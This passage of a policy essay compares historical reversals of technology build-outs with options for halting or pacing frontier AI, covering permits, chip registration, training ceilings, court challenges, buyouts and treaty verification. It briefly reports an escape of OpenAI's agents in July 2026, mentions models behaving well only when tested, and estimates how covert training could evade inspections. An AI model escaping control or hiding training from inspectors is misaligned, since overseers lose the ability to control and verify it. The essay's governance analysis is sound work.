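The share of the cost still to be paid is a better guide to whether a project will be reversed. None of the 60 reactors that American utilities cancelled before 1980 had reached construction, so nearly all their cost was still unpaid. Zwentendorf counts against this explanation, because Austria had already paid for the whole plant. But the sunk-cost rule describes what a profit-seeking owner will do, and Zwentendorf's owners wanted to open it. The voters who stopped them were considering the plant's danger as well as its cost.

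The American reactors are also the best evidence that weak demand matters. Growth in electricity use averaged 7.3% a year in the 1960s, 4.6% in the 1970s and 2.8% in the 1980s, and it has stayed below 1% since 2000, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). Slowing demand helps explain why the halt lasted even when the government tried to end it. New subsidies in 2005 led companies to start four reactors, but they abandoned two and finished the other two late and far over budget, according to AIER (2026), a free-market research institute.

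Other writers blame regulation. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (Heninger, 2023) reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) calls the rising costs a policy choice, since some other countries avoided them. China's nuclear output grew by almost 800% in two decades while America's stayed level. The two accounts are compatible if they explain different things. American orders had already collapsed by 1975, before anyone knew what the reactors of the late 1970s would cost, so demand and finance explain the timing better. High costs help to explain why utilities did not start ordering again. Germany is a counterexample to the weak-demand explanation, because the reactors' owners still expected to profit from selling the electricity and sued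 for compensation when parliament closed them.

Having a single decision-maker mattered most for the American supersonic airliner, which Congress ended by refusing one appropriation. Fibre investment, however, collapsed without a central decision, as thousands of investors and lenders reached the same conclusion within about two years.

Germany's reactor closures are the clearest evidence that substitutes matter, because the country had other power stations and well-connected neighbours and could close reactors without blackouts. Concorde is the clearest counterexample, because the British and French governments built it even though ordinary jets carried the same passengers for much less. Substitutes can also undermine a reversal, as when a developer that loses one data-centre site builds on another.

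Fukushima is the only accident in the table that closed working plants within days. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors, and Austria had held its referendum, before Three Mile Island. In July 2026 the escape of OpenAI's agents helped prompt calls for a slowdown, but by early December no developer had stopped training because of it.

An agreement between rivals made it safer for Congress to close Safeguard. Five years earlier, Congress had given up the supersonic airliner without such an agreement, while Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued with theirs. Agreements can also stop a government from withdrawing, as the Concorde treaty did.

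These explanations work better in combination, once the cases are divided by whether the owners wanted to continue. American utilities and fibre investors no longer expected a profit, so they stopped without a law requiring it. Owners who wanted to continue stopped only when a public body withheld money they needed, as with the American supersonic airliner, or permission to operate, as with the plants in Austria and Germany. The American government owned Safeguard and could close it directly. The British government controlled half of Concorde's money but could not withdraw it cheaply on its own. An American town can refuse permission for one data centre but not for the whole industry, and no government has yet refused permission to train a frontier model.

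This pattern comes from the same nine rows that it explains, so they cannot also test it. For that, it needs other cases.

### Research on technologies that people gave up

*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, lists several dozen possible cases of technologies that were delayed or deliberately abandoned. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, and Japan's rulers restricted firearms for 250 years. The abandoned projects include radiological "death dust" weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to protect radio communications.

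Maas argues that people underestimate how often technologies are abandoned. A technology that nobody built leaves few records, and historians may later assume that it could never have worked. In a few cases, the people in charge do seem to have abandoned a technology because of treaty commitments, public pressure or concern about risk. But Maas's essay is a first survey and does not examine any case in depth. A list of abandoned technologies also can't show how often abandonment happens, because it leaves out the technologies that went ahead. Nuclear weapons are the exception. Maas counts 31 to 38 national programmes that governments undertook or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them.

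Heninger studied fewer cases more closely. The AI Impacts project looks for "resisted temptations", cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Heninger investigated nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere) and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

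Heninger estimated what the United States gave up by not building more nuclear power. If reactors replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, and each megawatt-hour cost $20 less, the saving would be $16 billion a year. Replacing gas would save almost nothing. The $20 figure is doubtful because it assumes that better regulation would let American companies build reactors far more cheaply, at roughly South Korean costs. Comparing countries gives firmer evidence that the technology alone did not determine the outcome. France and Italy had access to the same technology, but France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, while Italy closed all of its reactors after a 1987 referendum, and 94% of its voters rejected a return to nuclear power in 2011.

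Heninger's colleague Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, argues that regulators lean towards refusal because they are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. He also argues that scientists have the most influence when a field is young. After the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Limits on use can also slow development, because companies that build less have fewer chances to learn how to build more cheaply.

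As Korzekwa concedes, the main doubt about these cases is whether anyone was really tempted. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but no company could collect most of that. A vaccine maker might have gained little by selling two months earlier. Germany's reactor owners are a better example because they knew what they were losing and went to court over it.

### Whether protest has ever stopped a technology

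Genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe are a test case that is not in the table. The companies that sold the seeds wanted to continue, and no accident had shown the crops to be dangerous. *Go Mobilize*, an essay based on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians, reports that opposition rose between 1996 and 1999 from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved GM crops, helped frighten the public. Campaigners persuaded the major supermarkets to remove GM ingredients. National governments, some of which included Green parties, banned crops that the European Union had approved, and from 1999 they blocked new approvals. In 2018 European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

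This fits the pattern, because governments and supermarkets controlled access to the customers. It also shows that protest can matter against private companies with a profitable product. But ordinary crops were an easy substitute, and GM food offered shoppers little. In 2023 the essay, whose author has taken part in AI protests, named a lack of political allies as the main obstacle to a pause in AI development. Since then, several members of Congress and candidates for governor have backed some form of pause.

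Larger studies are less encouraging about protest, at least at the national level. Giugni (2007) compared environmental, antinuclear and peace protests in the United States from 1977 to 1995 with changes in policy over time, and found that the movements had little or no effect unless protest coincided with favourable public opinion and political allies. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, combined statistics with case studies of antinuclear movements in 18 wealthy countries before Chernobyl. The movements' outcomes depended on public opinion, conflict among political leaders, the country's institutions and how achievable the movement's goal was. Most of these factors favoured the movement in Austria in 1978.

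Protesters do better against single projects. *Movements shaping climate futures* (Temper, Avila and colleagues, 2020) mapped 649 energy projects that met local resistance and found that more than a quarter were cancelled, suspended or delayed. Low-carbon projects provoked as much conflict as fossil-fuel ones. *Environmental conflicts and defenders* compared up to 2,743 conflicts and found that cancellation rates differed significantly with how early people mobilised, how many forms of protest they used and whether they went to court.

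The project studies and the national studies are compatible, because opponents can block many sites while the industry continues elsewhere. Heninger thinks local victories can grow into a national movement, and cites the cancellation of a reactor at Bodega Bay, California, in the 1960s. But the organisations that came out of such fights never defeated American nuclear power in a national vote.

### The limits of the evidence

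Most of the cases in the table are there because they are famous, and a project that collapses after a public fight is more memorable than one that opens on schedule. Research on protest has a similar problem. *A systematic review of the outcomes of sustained environmental collective action* covered 113 studies, of which 37 claimed complete success and only 18 claimed mostly failure. It found that the studies often lacked consistent evidence for their causal claims, and it called for more research on failures. Maas's forgotten technologies suggest a bias in the other direction, so the two errors may partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more types of case, including fracking and airships, that the project has not investigated.

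Few of the cases involve private capital on a scale close to AI's. Fibre comes closest, and there the investors themselves ended the build-out. The table contains no example of a government halting a privately financed build-out of this size against its owners' wishes. Other cases might suggest different lessons. IAPP's *A view from DC* compares AI with the American railways, whose builders often went bankrupt while the network kept growing.

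It is also hard to know what would have happened without protest. Suppose a project had a 40% chance of cancellation if nobody protested and 60% if people did, so that protest added 20 percentage points. A historian who knows only that the project was cancelled can't work out either figure, and might assume that protest made cancellation certain, which would credit the protesters with 60 points. Comparing many projects helps, but people may protest most against projects that are already weak.

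*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and notes the same difficulties: single cases, biased records and no way to rerun events. Hatz still finds the comparison useful where the technologies differ. It can help explain why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software, or serve as a reminder that governments once seriously discussed international control of all dangerous nuclear activities. These uses are safer than estimating the probability of success from a handful of precedents.

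### How AI differs

AI earns money much sooner than most of the technologies in the table. A developer can train and release a model within a year, as a commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out, whereas a utility waited about ten years for a reactor to earn anything. Early revenue does not guarantee a profit, as OpenAI's losses show, but it does mean that the product has customers who would object to losing it. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a technology had a long path to an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, or when one institution controlled it. AI meets neither condition to the same degree.

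AI's military value is another obstacle to reversal. No government in the table gave up a weapon it trusted to work. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are the best evidence that governments sometimes give up such weapons, although many of the countries involved had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

Broad use makes closing existing capacity harder than halting new training, because a halt to training would let people keep the models they already use. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects the economy, armed forces and daily life to grow more dependent on AI, and thinks this would be difficult to undo. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. Widely used technologies can still be given up. Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology* observes that the use of the pesticide DDT and of ozone-depleting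 aerosols fell dramatically. But farmers and manufacturers had substitutes for those.

Other features make AI easier to stop. AI chips last only a few years, so companies have to keep deciding whether to continue, much as Congress had to vote each year on the supersonic airliner. However, companies have already made some of those decisions by signing long supply contracts.

Nearly all advanced AI chips come from a small number of factories, which depend on a few makers of memory and of the machines that print circuits. AI is therefore closer to having a single point of decision than one would expect from its many owners. Most of the world's AI computing power also sits in relatively few large data centres, according to Barnett. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) reports that the loudest opposition to AI has concentrated on them. One reason may be that the buildings are easy to find,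 although what happens inside them is less visible.

The advantage of large, visible sites may not last. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips today, but Barnett cites estimates suggesting that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 1,200 in four years. At the higher rate, it would need about 28 in two years. Running a finished model takes only a few chips, and its weights fit on an ordinary storage drive. New York could prove Shoreham would never run again by dismantling it, but nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. A halt to training therefore works best before developers have trained the model that worries people.

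## What governments can still do after the money is committed

If a government waits for proof that AI is dangerous, the dangerous model may already exist by the time it acts, but if it acts early, it may write into law a measure that doesn't work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", and it is close to the one Collingridge described for older technologies. Governments can lessen the dilemma by choosing measures that are easy to tighten or drop later. How easy that is depends largely on whether a measure applies to sunk, committed or planned spending.

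### Conditions on permits

Conditions are easiest to impose before a developer has its permit, because the developer has spent little and has no approval to defend in court. A state can require new data centres to pay for their own grid connections, use less power when the grid is short of supply, or report how many chips they hold.

Such conditions can change or stop individual sites, but they cannot halt training, and a developer that dislikes them can apply in another state. Announcing them early can start a rush for permits if projects permitted before the deadline are exempt. A government can prevent the rush by stopping approvals before it writes the rules, as New York did.

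A permit can also state when the government may change it. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, and its permit allows the state to close it after five years under stated conditions. If investors see a 10% chance of closure and would lose $4 billion from it, the clause costs them $400 million on average, or 4% of the data centre's cost. The state gets a stronger position in court, because the owner built the data centre knowing that the permit might change. Officials may still be unwilling to use the clause if the county depends on the data centre's taxes by the time they could.

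### Conditions on the next chips

Data centres need new chips every few years, so a government can regulate the chips without regulating the buildings. It could require owners to register each advanced chip, disclose its location and admit inspectors.

How quickly such a rule would cover companies' chips would depend on whether they were still expanding. The company described earlier doubled its orders every year until it owned 310,000 chips, each of which lasts five years. The table shows how much of its fleet a rule would cover if it applied only to later purchases.

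| Years after the rule begins | Company only replaces old chips | Company keeps doubling its orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 52% |
| 2 | 10% | 77% |
| 3 | 23% | 90% |
| 4 | 48% | 97% |

During a boom, a rule that applied only to new chips, and not to those companies already owned, would cover most of the fleet within two years. After a crash, it would take about four years to cover half.

Companies could register the chips they have already ordered and still honor their contracts. A ban on delivery would be much more expensive, and whether the buyer or the supplier bore the loss would depend on the terms of each contract.

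The American government already requires licences to export the most advanced chips to China, so its officials have some experience of tracking sales, but much less of tracking chips for years afterwards. A company could also avoid the rule by stockpiling chips before it takes effect, or by renting them in a country without such a rule. If training becomes efficient enough, it may be possible to train a dangerous model on older chips that nobody had to register.

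### Limits on training and use

Governments could limit the training of stronger models while still letting owners earn money from their data centres. Some laws already define the largest models by the computing used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a 2025 Californian law uses a threshold of 10^26. Developers of models above these thresholds must assess and report risks, but the thresholds do not limit how large a model they may train.

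A government could turn such a threshold into a ceiling, but a fixed ceiling would allow more capable models every year. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, a ceiling of 10^26 operations would in four years allow a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10^27 operations to train today. The government would have to keep lowering the ceiling or base it on tests of what models can do, which developers can run only once a model is at least partly trained.

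Governments can limit the use of finished models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market. Such an order would not stop the company from using the model in its own research. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to close that gap.

Either limit would mainly cost companies the income they expected from stronger models or wider use. A developer that had borrowed against that income might fail, even though it could still legally run its data centres.

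### How courts protect money already spent

The American government's attempts to stop Revolution Wind show how hard it can be to halt a project after approving it. The wind farm has 65 turbines off Rhode Island and cost $6.2 billion. The Danish energy company Ørsted leads the project and co-owns it with Skyborn Renewables. The federal government approved it in 2023, and construction began that August.

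On 22 August 2025, when the wind farm was 80% complete, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), the federal agency that leases the seabed for energy, ordered work at sea to stop. It cited national security concerns but did not explain them. The company sued, saying it was losing $2 million a day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Revolution Wind, LLC v. Burgum*.

Revolution Wind's *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Stay Pending Review* (2025) relied heavily on past spending. The company had spent or committed about $5 billion because it trusted the government's approvals, and cancelling would add more than $1 billion in costs for breaking contracts. Past spending matters in American administrative law, although an economist would ignore it when deciding whether the wind farm was worth finishing. An agency that reverses its position has to explain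 why, show that it knows it is changing course, and consider how much others have relied on its earlier decision.

BOEM explained its order in three sentences. The company also quoted the government's lawyers, who had told the same court in 2024 that a developer who followed the rules "should be able to rely on its permits".

Judge Royce Lamberth let work on Revolution Wind resume on 22 September 2025 while the case continued. He called the government's conduct the height of "arbitrary and capricious action", E&E News reports in *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind*. On 22 December the government issued a second order, which stopped five offshore wind projects for 90 days and cited a new classified report. By then Revolution Wind had installed 58 of its 65 turbines, and it had hired its installation ships only until February, according to The Maritime Executive. Lamberth lifted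 the second order on 12 January 2026.

Lamberth also let construction resume on Sunrise Wind, another Ørsted project, which was only 45% complete but had cost $7 billion. He noted that every court to consider the question had found that losing the specialised ships would cause irreparable harm, according to JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026).

On 9 October 2026 the government tried a third time, asking a court to send Revolution Wind's approval back for review (WindAction's *Trump Administration asks court to let it re-evaluate Revolution Wind's COP*). By then the company had installed every turbine and was selling power. The wind farm has since reached full capacity, according to Canary Media's *A third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational*.

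The government did better against Atlantic Shores, a project off New Jersey that had not begun construction at sea. In August 2026 a federal court let BOEM reconsider the project's permits, citing a "lack of prejudice" to the developer (Zhang 2026, *Trump admin to reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores wind project*).

Governments may still be able to stop an approved project despite the Revolution Wind rulings. The rulings were preliminary and rested largely on the government's poor explanation of its decision. An agency that published its evidence, gave the owner a hearing and weighed the losses might win. The rules that require agencies to explain a change of course do not apply to Congress, so a new law would be harder to challenge.

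Owners could still challenge a new law under the US Constitution, which requires compensation when the government takes private property. In a 1978 case about New York's Grand Central Terminal, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh how much the owner lost, how far the rule upset the expectations behind its investment, and what kind of action the government had taken. The first two factors would weigh heavily against an order to close a working data centre, but less against a limit on training, because the chips could still serve customers. In Germany, the highest court required little compensation for reactors that the state had closed but not taken for itself.

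A data-centre owner with a permit and a half-finished building is therefore in a similar position to Revolution Wind. In many American states, a developer who has done substantial work under a valid permit also gains a right to finish under the old rules. The developer of a frontier model has less protection because no American agency has to approve a training run, so the developer could not claim that the government had approved it and then changed its mind.

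Customers may have a case too, because judges consider the public interest. Connecticut's energy department, DEEP, estimated that losing Revolution Wind would cost New England's electricity customers roughly $500 million a year. Hospitals or businesses that depended on an AI service could make a similar argument against a sudden closure.

### Paying owners to stop

The same administration found it easier to buy out companies that had not started building. Between March and September 2026 it made a dozen agreements with six offshore wind developers, which gave up their leases in return for $3.9 billion, according to Roll Call's *New critique of offshore wind clawbacks* (2026). Projects on those leases could have had a capacity of 19.2 gigawatts.

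That means the government paid about $200 million per gigawatt, roughly 2% of the $8.8 billion or so per gigawatt it cost to build Revolution Wind. The price was low because the companies had paid for little more than the leases and no longer expected to get permits. The German energy company RWE, which received $1.22 billion, said it saw no way to get them "for the foreseeable future".

The French company TotalEnergies received $928 million, the full price of its two leases. It first had to invest the same amount in American oil and gas, and it promised not to develop any new offshore wind farms in the United States, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior and TotalEnergies Agree to End Offshore Wind Projects* (2026). One of the gas investments in the deal was a plant extension that TotalEnergies had agreed to six months earlier, so to that extent the government paid for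 an investment that would have happened anyway.

A government could buy out planned data centres for a similarly small share of their cost by refunding what developers had spent on land and grid applications. Buying out signed orders would be far more expensive. Paying off a tenth of the hyperscalers' $3 trillion in commitments at face value would cost $300 billion, about 100 times what Germany paid its reactor owners. Companies might also announce data centres in the hope of being paid to cancel them, or use the payment to build elsewhere. To prevent companies from building elsewhere, an AI agreement would need a promise not to buy more chips in any country, similar to TotalEnergies' promise to build no new wind farms.

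The government paid for the wind buyouts from the judgment fund, which it uses to pay court judgments and settlements without a new vote in Congress. Nine Democratic state attorneys general have sued over this use of the fund. If they lose, later presidents may be able to make similar payments to companies in other industries, including AI companies that claim the government has harmed them.

### Why a backstop would make reversal harder

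On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal backstop could make loans for AI infrastructure cheaper and let the company borrow more against its equity. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. Sam Altman added that the company did not want guarantees for its data centres, although it had discussed them for American chip factories. In October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

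In response to Friar's remarks, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on social media that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other developers would replace any that failed. That is the administration's stated position, but the post does not bind Congress or a later president. The government also supports the industry indirectly. Two weeks after the dispute, the Department of Energy announced a $1 billion loan to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. The loan is less risky than guaranteeing a data centre, because other customers could use the electricity if Microsoft left.

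A government loan guarantee encourages companies to build too much, because lenders worry less about whether a data centre will pay for itself. It would also make the government lose money by regulating. Suppose the government guarantees $100 billion of a developer's loans, and lenders could recover half of that if the developer failed. If the chance of failure is 10%, the guarantee costs taxpayers $5 billion on average. A law that halted the training of stronger models might raise the chance to 60% and the average cost to $30 billion. Officials who wanted to stop a dangerous model would then have to justify an extra $25 billion in expected losses.

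A government that wants to support AI can avoid this conflict by paying a fixed grant, which costs the same whether or not it later restricts the technology.

### When a ban moves the work abroad

In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining, in which specialised computers compete to add records to the digital currency's ledger and earn new coins. Provinces closed mines over the following weeks. The table shows the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's estimates of where the world's mining power was.

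| | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% | 4% | 1% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 17% | 8% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35% | 18% |
| January 2022 | 21% | 38% | 13% |

The world's total Bitcoin mining power fell by about half between May and July 2021 and returned to its earlier peak by around the end of the year. Some miners shipped their machines abroad, and companies elsewhere installed new ones. China's ban therefore interrupted the growth of mining for about seven months and moved much of the industry to other countries.

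China's apparent recovery from nothing to a fifth of world mining suggests that many miners had never stopped. The Cambridge researchers, who locate miners by internet addresses that miners can disguise, concluded that substantial covert mining had developed. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had about 14% of world mining, some of it using cheap surplus electricity in Xinjiang.

Like a ban on Bitcoin mining, a national ban on frontier training could move the work abroad, but training would be harder to hide at home than mining. Bitcoin miners can spread their machines over many small buildings because each machine works almost independently. In a frontier training run, thousands of chips normally have to exchange data constantly, so developers put them close together in buildings with very large power supplies. Running a finished model requires less coordination between chips,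 so covert use of a banned model would be more like covert mining.

Developers would also find it harder to move than miners did. They would need sites with enough power, and the American government could refuse to license the export of their chips. It could apply a ban to American companies wherever they trained their models. None of these measures would stop a Chinese developer that used its own country's chips.

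### What an agreement would have to verify

Rival governments could agree to stop together, but each would want proof that the others had stopped. In the 1970s, governments could verify limits on missile defences by using satellites to count large radars and launchers. To verify an AI agreement, inspectors would have to find the chips and then determine what they were being used for.

Suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 98% of them. The missing 200,000 would be enough for two training runs of 100,000 chips each. Inspectors would have to account for 99.9% to reduce the missing number to 10,000. The gap would matter less if the missing chips were scattered. A group of 100,000 chips needs more than 100 megawatts, so inspectors could also look for large, unexplained uses of electricity.

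Inspectors would have to determine whether chips at known sites were training models or serving customers. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips periodically save a record of the model weights they hold. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run had produced the saved weights. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the run to check the developer's account. This would require cooperation from developers and chip makers, and a way to protect trade secrets.

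The checks also have to be frequent. If a forbidden run takes 90 days, and inspectors visit every 30 days with an even chance of detecting it each time, the run has a one-in-eight chance of finishing undetected. If better methods shorten the run to 30 days, that chance rises to one in two.

Governments would find research on better training methods the hardest to monitor, because much of it needs relatively few chips. An agreement could therefore give them fair confidence that nobody was running a very large training project, but much less confidence that nobody was developing methods that make such a project unnecessary.

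### Whether a pause stores up a later jump

Some critics of a pause expect AI development to catch up quickly when it ends, because chips would keep improving in the meantime. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, developers could buy almost six times as much for the same money after a five-year pause. Models might then improve so suddenly that society would have less time to adapt than without a pause. Writers on AI call this stored-up potential an overhang.

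AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for precedents of overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress. A precedent had to show steady improvement, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then unusually fast growth made possible by better components.

The closest example was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Builders of record-breaking cars could not easily buy these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they did not quite reach the earlier trend. Progress in optical cables also paused and then caught up, but a technical obstacle caused that pause, and engineers had to make three changes at once to overcome it.

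AI Impacts suggests several reasons why progress rarely catches up after a ban. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Strict guidelines replaced American scientists' 1974 ban on combining DNA from different organisms, for example. Investors and students also turn to other fields during a ban, and suppliers invest less when they lose a major customer. AI accounts for a large share of the world's purchases of advanced chips, so chips would probably improve more slowly during a pause. AI Impacts concludes that progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, but considers a jump plausible.

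The search is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest, because few of them include a pause of the right kind. The graph of the land speed record does include one, and the record jumped after the pause.

How much training could jump after a pause would also depend on what the government paused. If it limited training but let companies keep buying chips, they would have a huge fleet of chips ready for training when the limit ended. If it stopped chip purchases, the fleet would shrink during the pause, and the jump would be much smaller. A government that limited only training could reduce the danger of a sudden jump by lifting the limit in steps, for example by letting the largest permitted training run double every six months.

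### What a downturn would change

If AI investment fell, some rules would cost companies less. For example, a law restricting new chip orders would do little harm to a company that had already stopped placing them. But struggling companies would argue that new rules could put them out of business, and workers who had lost their jobs might agree.

Past crashes have led to both new rules and rescues. In July 2002, nine days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy, President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts. The law dealt with the fraud but did nothing about overbuilding. During the 2008 financial crisis, Congress authorised $700 billion within weeks to rescue the banks, but did not pass the main law regulating them more strictly until 2010.

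A rescue can also give a government bargaining power. In May 2009, while General Motors and Chrysler depended on federal loans, they and other car makers accepted tougher fuel-economy standards. The loans were probably only part of the reason, since California was also threatening to impose its own standards.

Whether governments would protect the AI industry in a crash probably depends on who lost money. If the losses fell on shareholders of profitable companies such as Alphabet, governments would have little economic reason for a rescue. If data-centre debt threatened banks, insurers and pension funds, the pressure would be much stronger, and officials could also argue that the armed forces needed the technology. A government that wanted to use a crash to slow AI would have to decide its terms beforehand, because companies would know that it could not negotiate for long in a panic. It might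 insist on inspections, or forbid rescued companies to spend the money on larger training runs.

### Three positions

People who want to halt AI by treaty, such as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that superintelligence may be close and that making it safe will take many years. They would give up large benefits to gain that time. People who want to pace AI development by law, such as Amodei, also take the danger seriously but think that developers can keep AI under control if tests and waiting periods give safety work time to catch up.

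In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend mainly on people and organisations, which change more slowly than models do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions and build resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

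Each position depends on facts that people still dispute.

| Position | What has to be true | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt by treaty | Safety work needs years, and the United States and China can verify a halt | Reliable safety methods arrive soon, or covert training becomes cheap |
| Pace by law | A delay of months is enough to make models safe, and tests reveal danger in time | Models behave well only when tested, or a rival uses the delay to overtake |
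| Accept rapid progress and build resilience | Harm spreads slowly enough for society to respond, and defenders can keep up with attackers | AI takes over open-ended research, or a single failure does irreversible damage |

The same evidence can support more than one policy. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed suggests there may be little time left, which favours a halt or a slower pace. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, so they could accept METR's estimate without changing their minds. Their view would be harder to defend if evidence showed that AI was improving just as quickly at choosing research questions and running organisations.

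The positions also differ in what happens if they turn out to be wrong. If the danger turns out to be small, a treaty would have delayed medical and economic benefits and given inspectors great power for little reason. If the danger is large and sudden, resilience might come too late. Pacing would do less harm than a halt if the danger is small, but could still fail if it is large. A person's choice therefore depends on both how likely and how bad they think each mistake would be.

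A treaty or a waiting period would leave today's models in use, so governments would still have to protect hospitals, power grids and software from people who misuse those models. Public services also need to be able to change AI suppliers. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) argues that governments should examine how far organisations depend on AI infrastructure, and how easily they could replace it, before that dependence becomes hard to undo. If a hospital can switch to another model, or work without one for a week, its patients are at less risk when its supplier fails or a government orders the model withdrawn.
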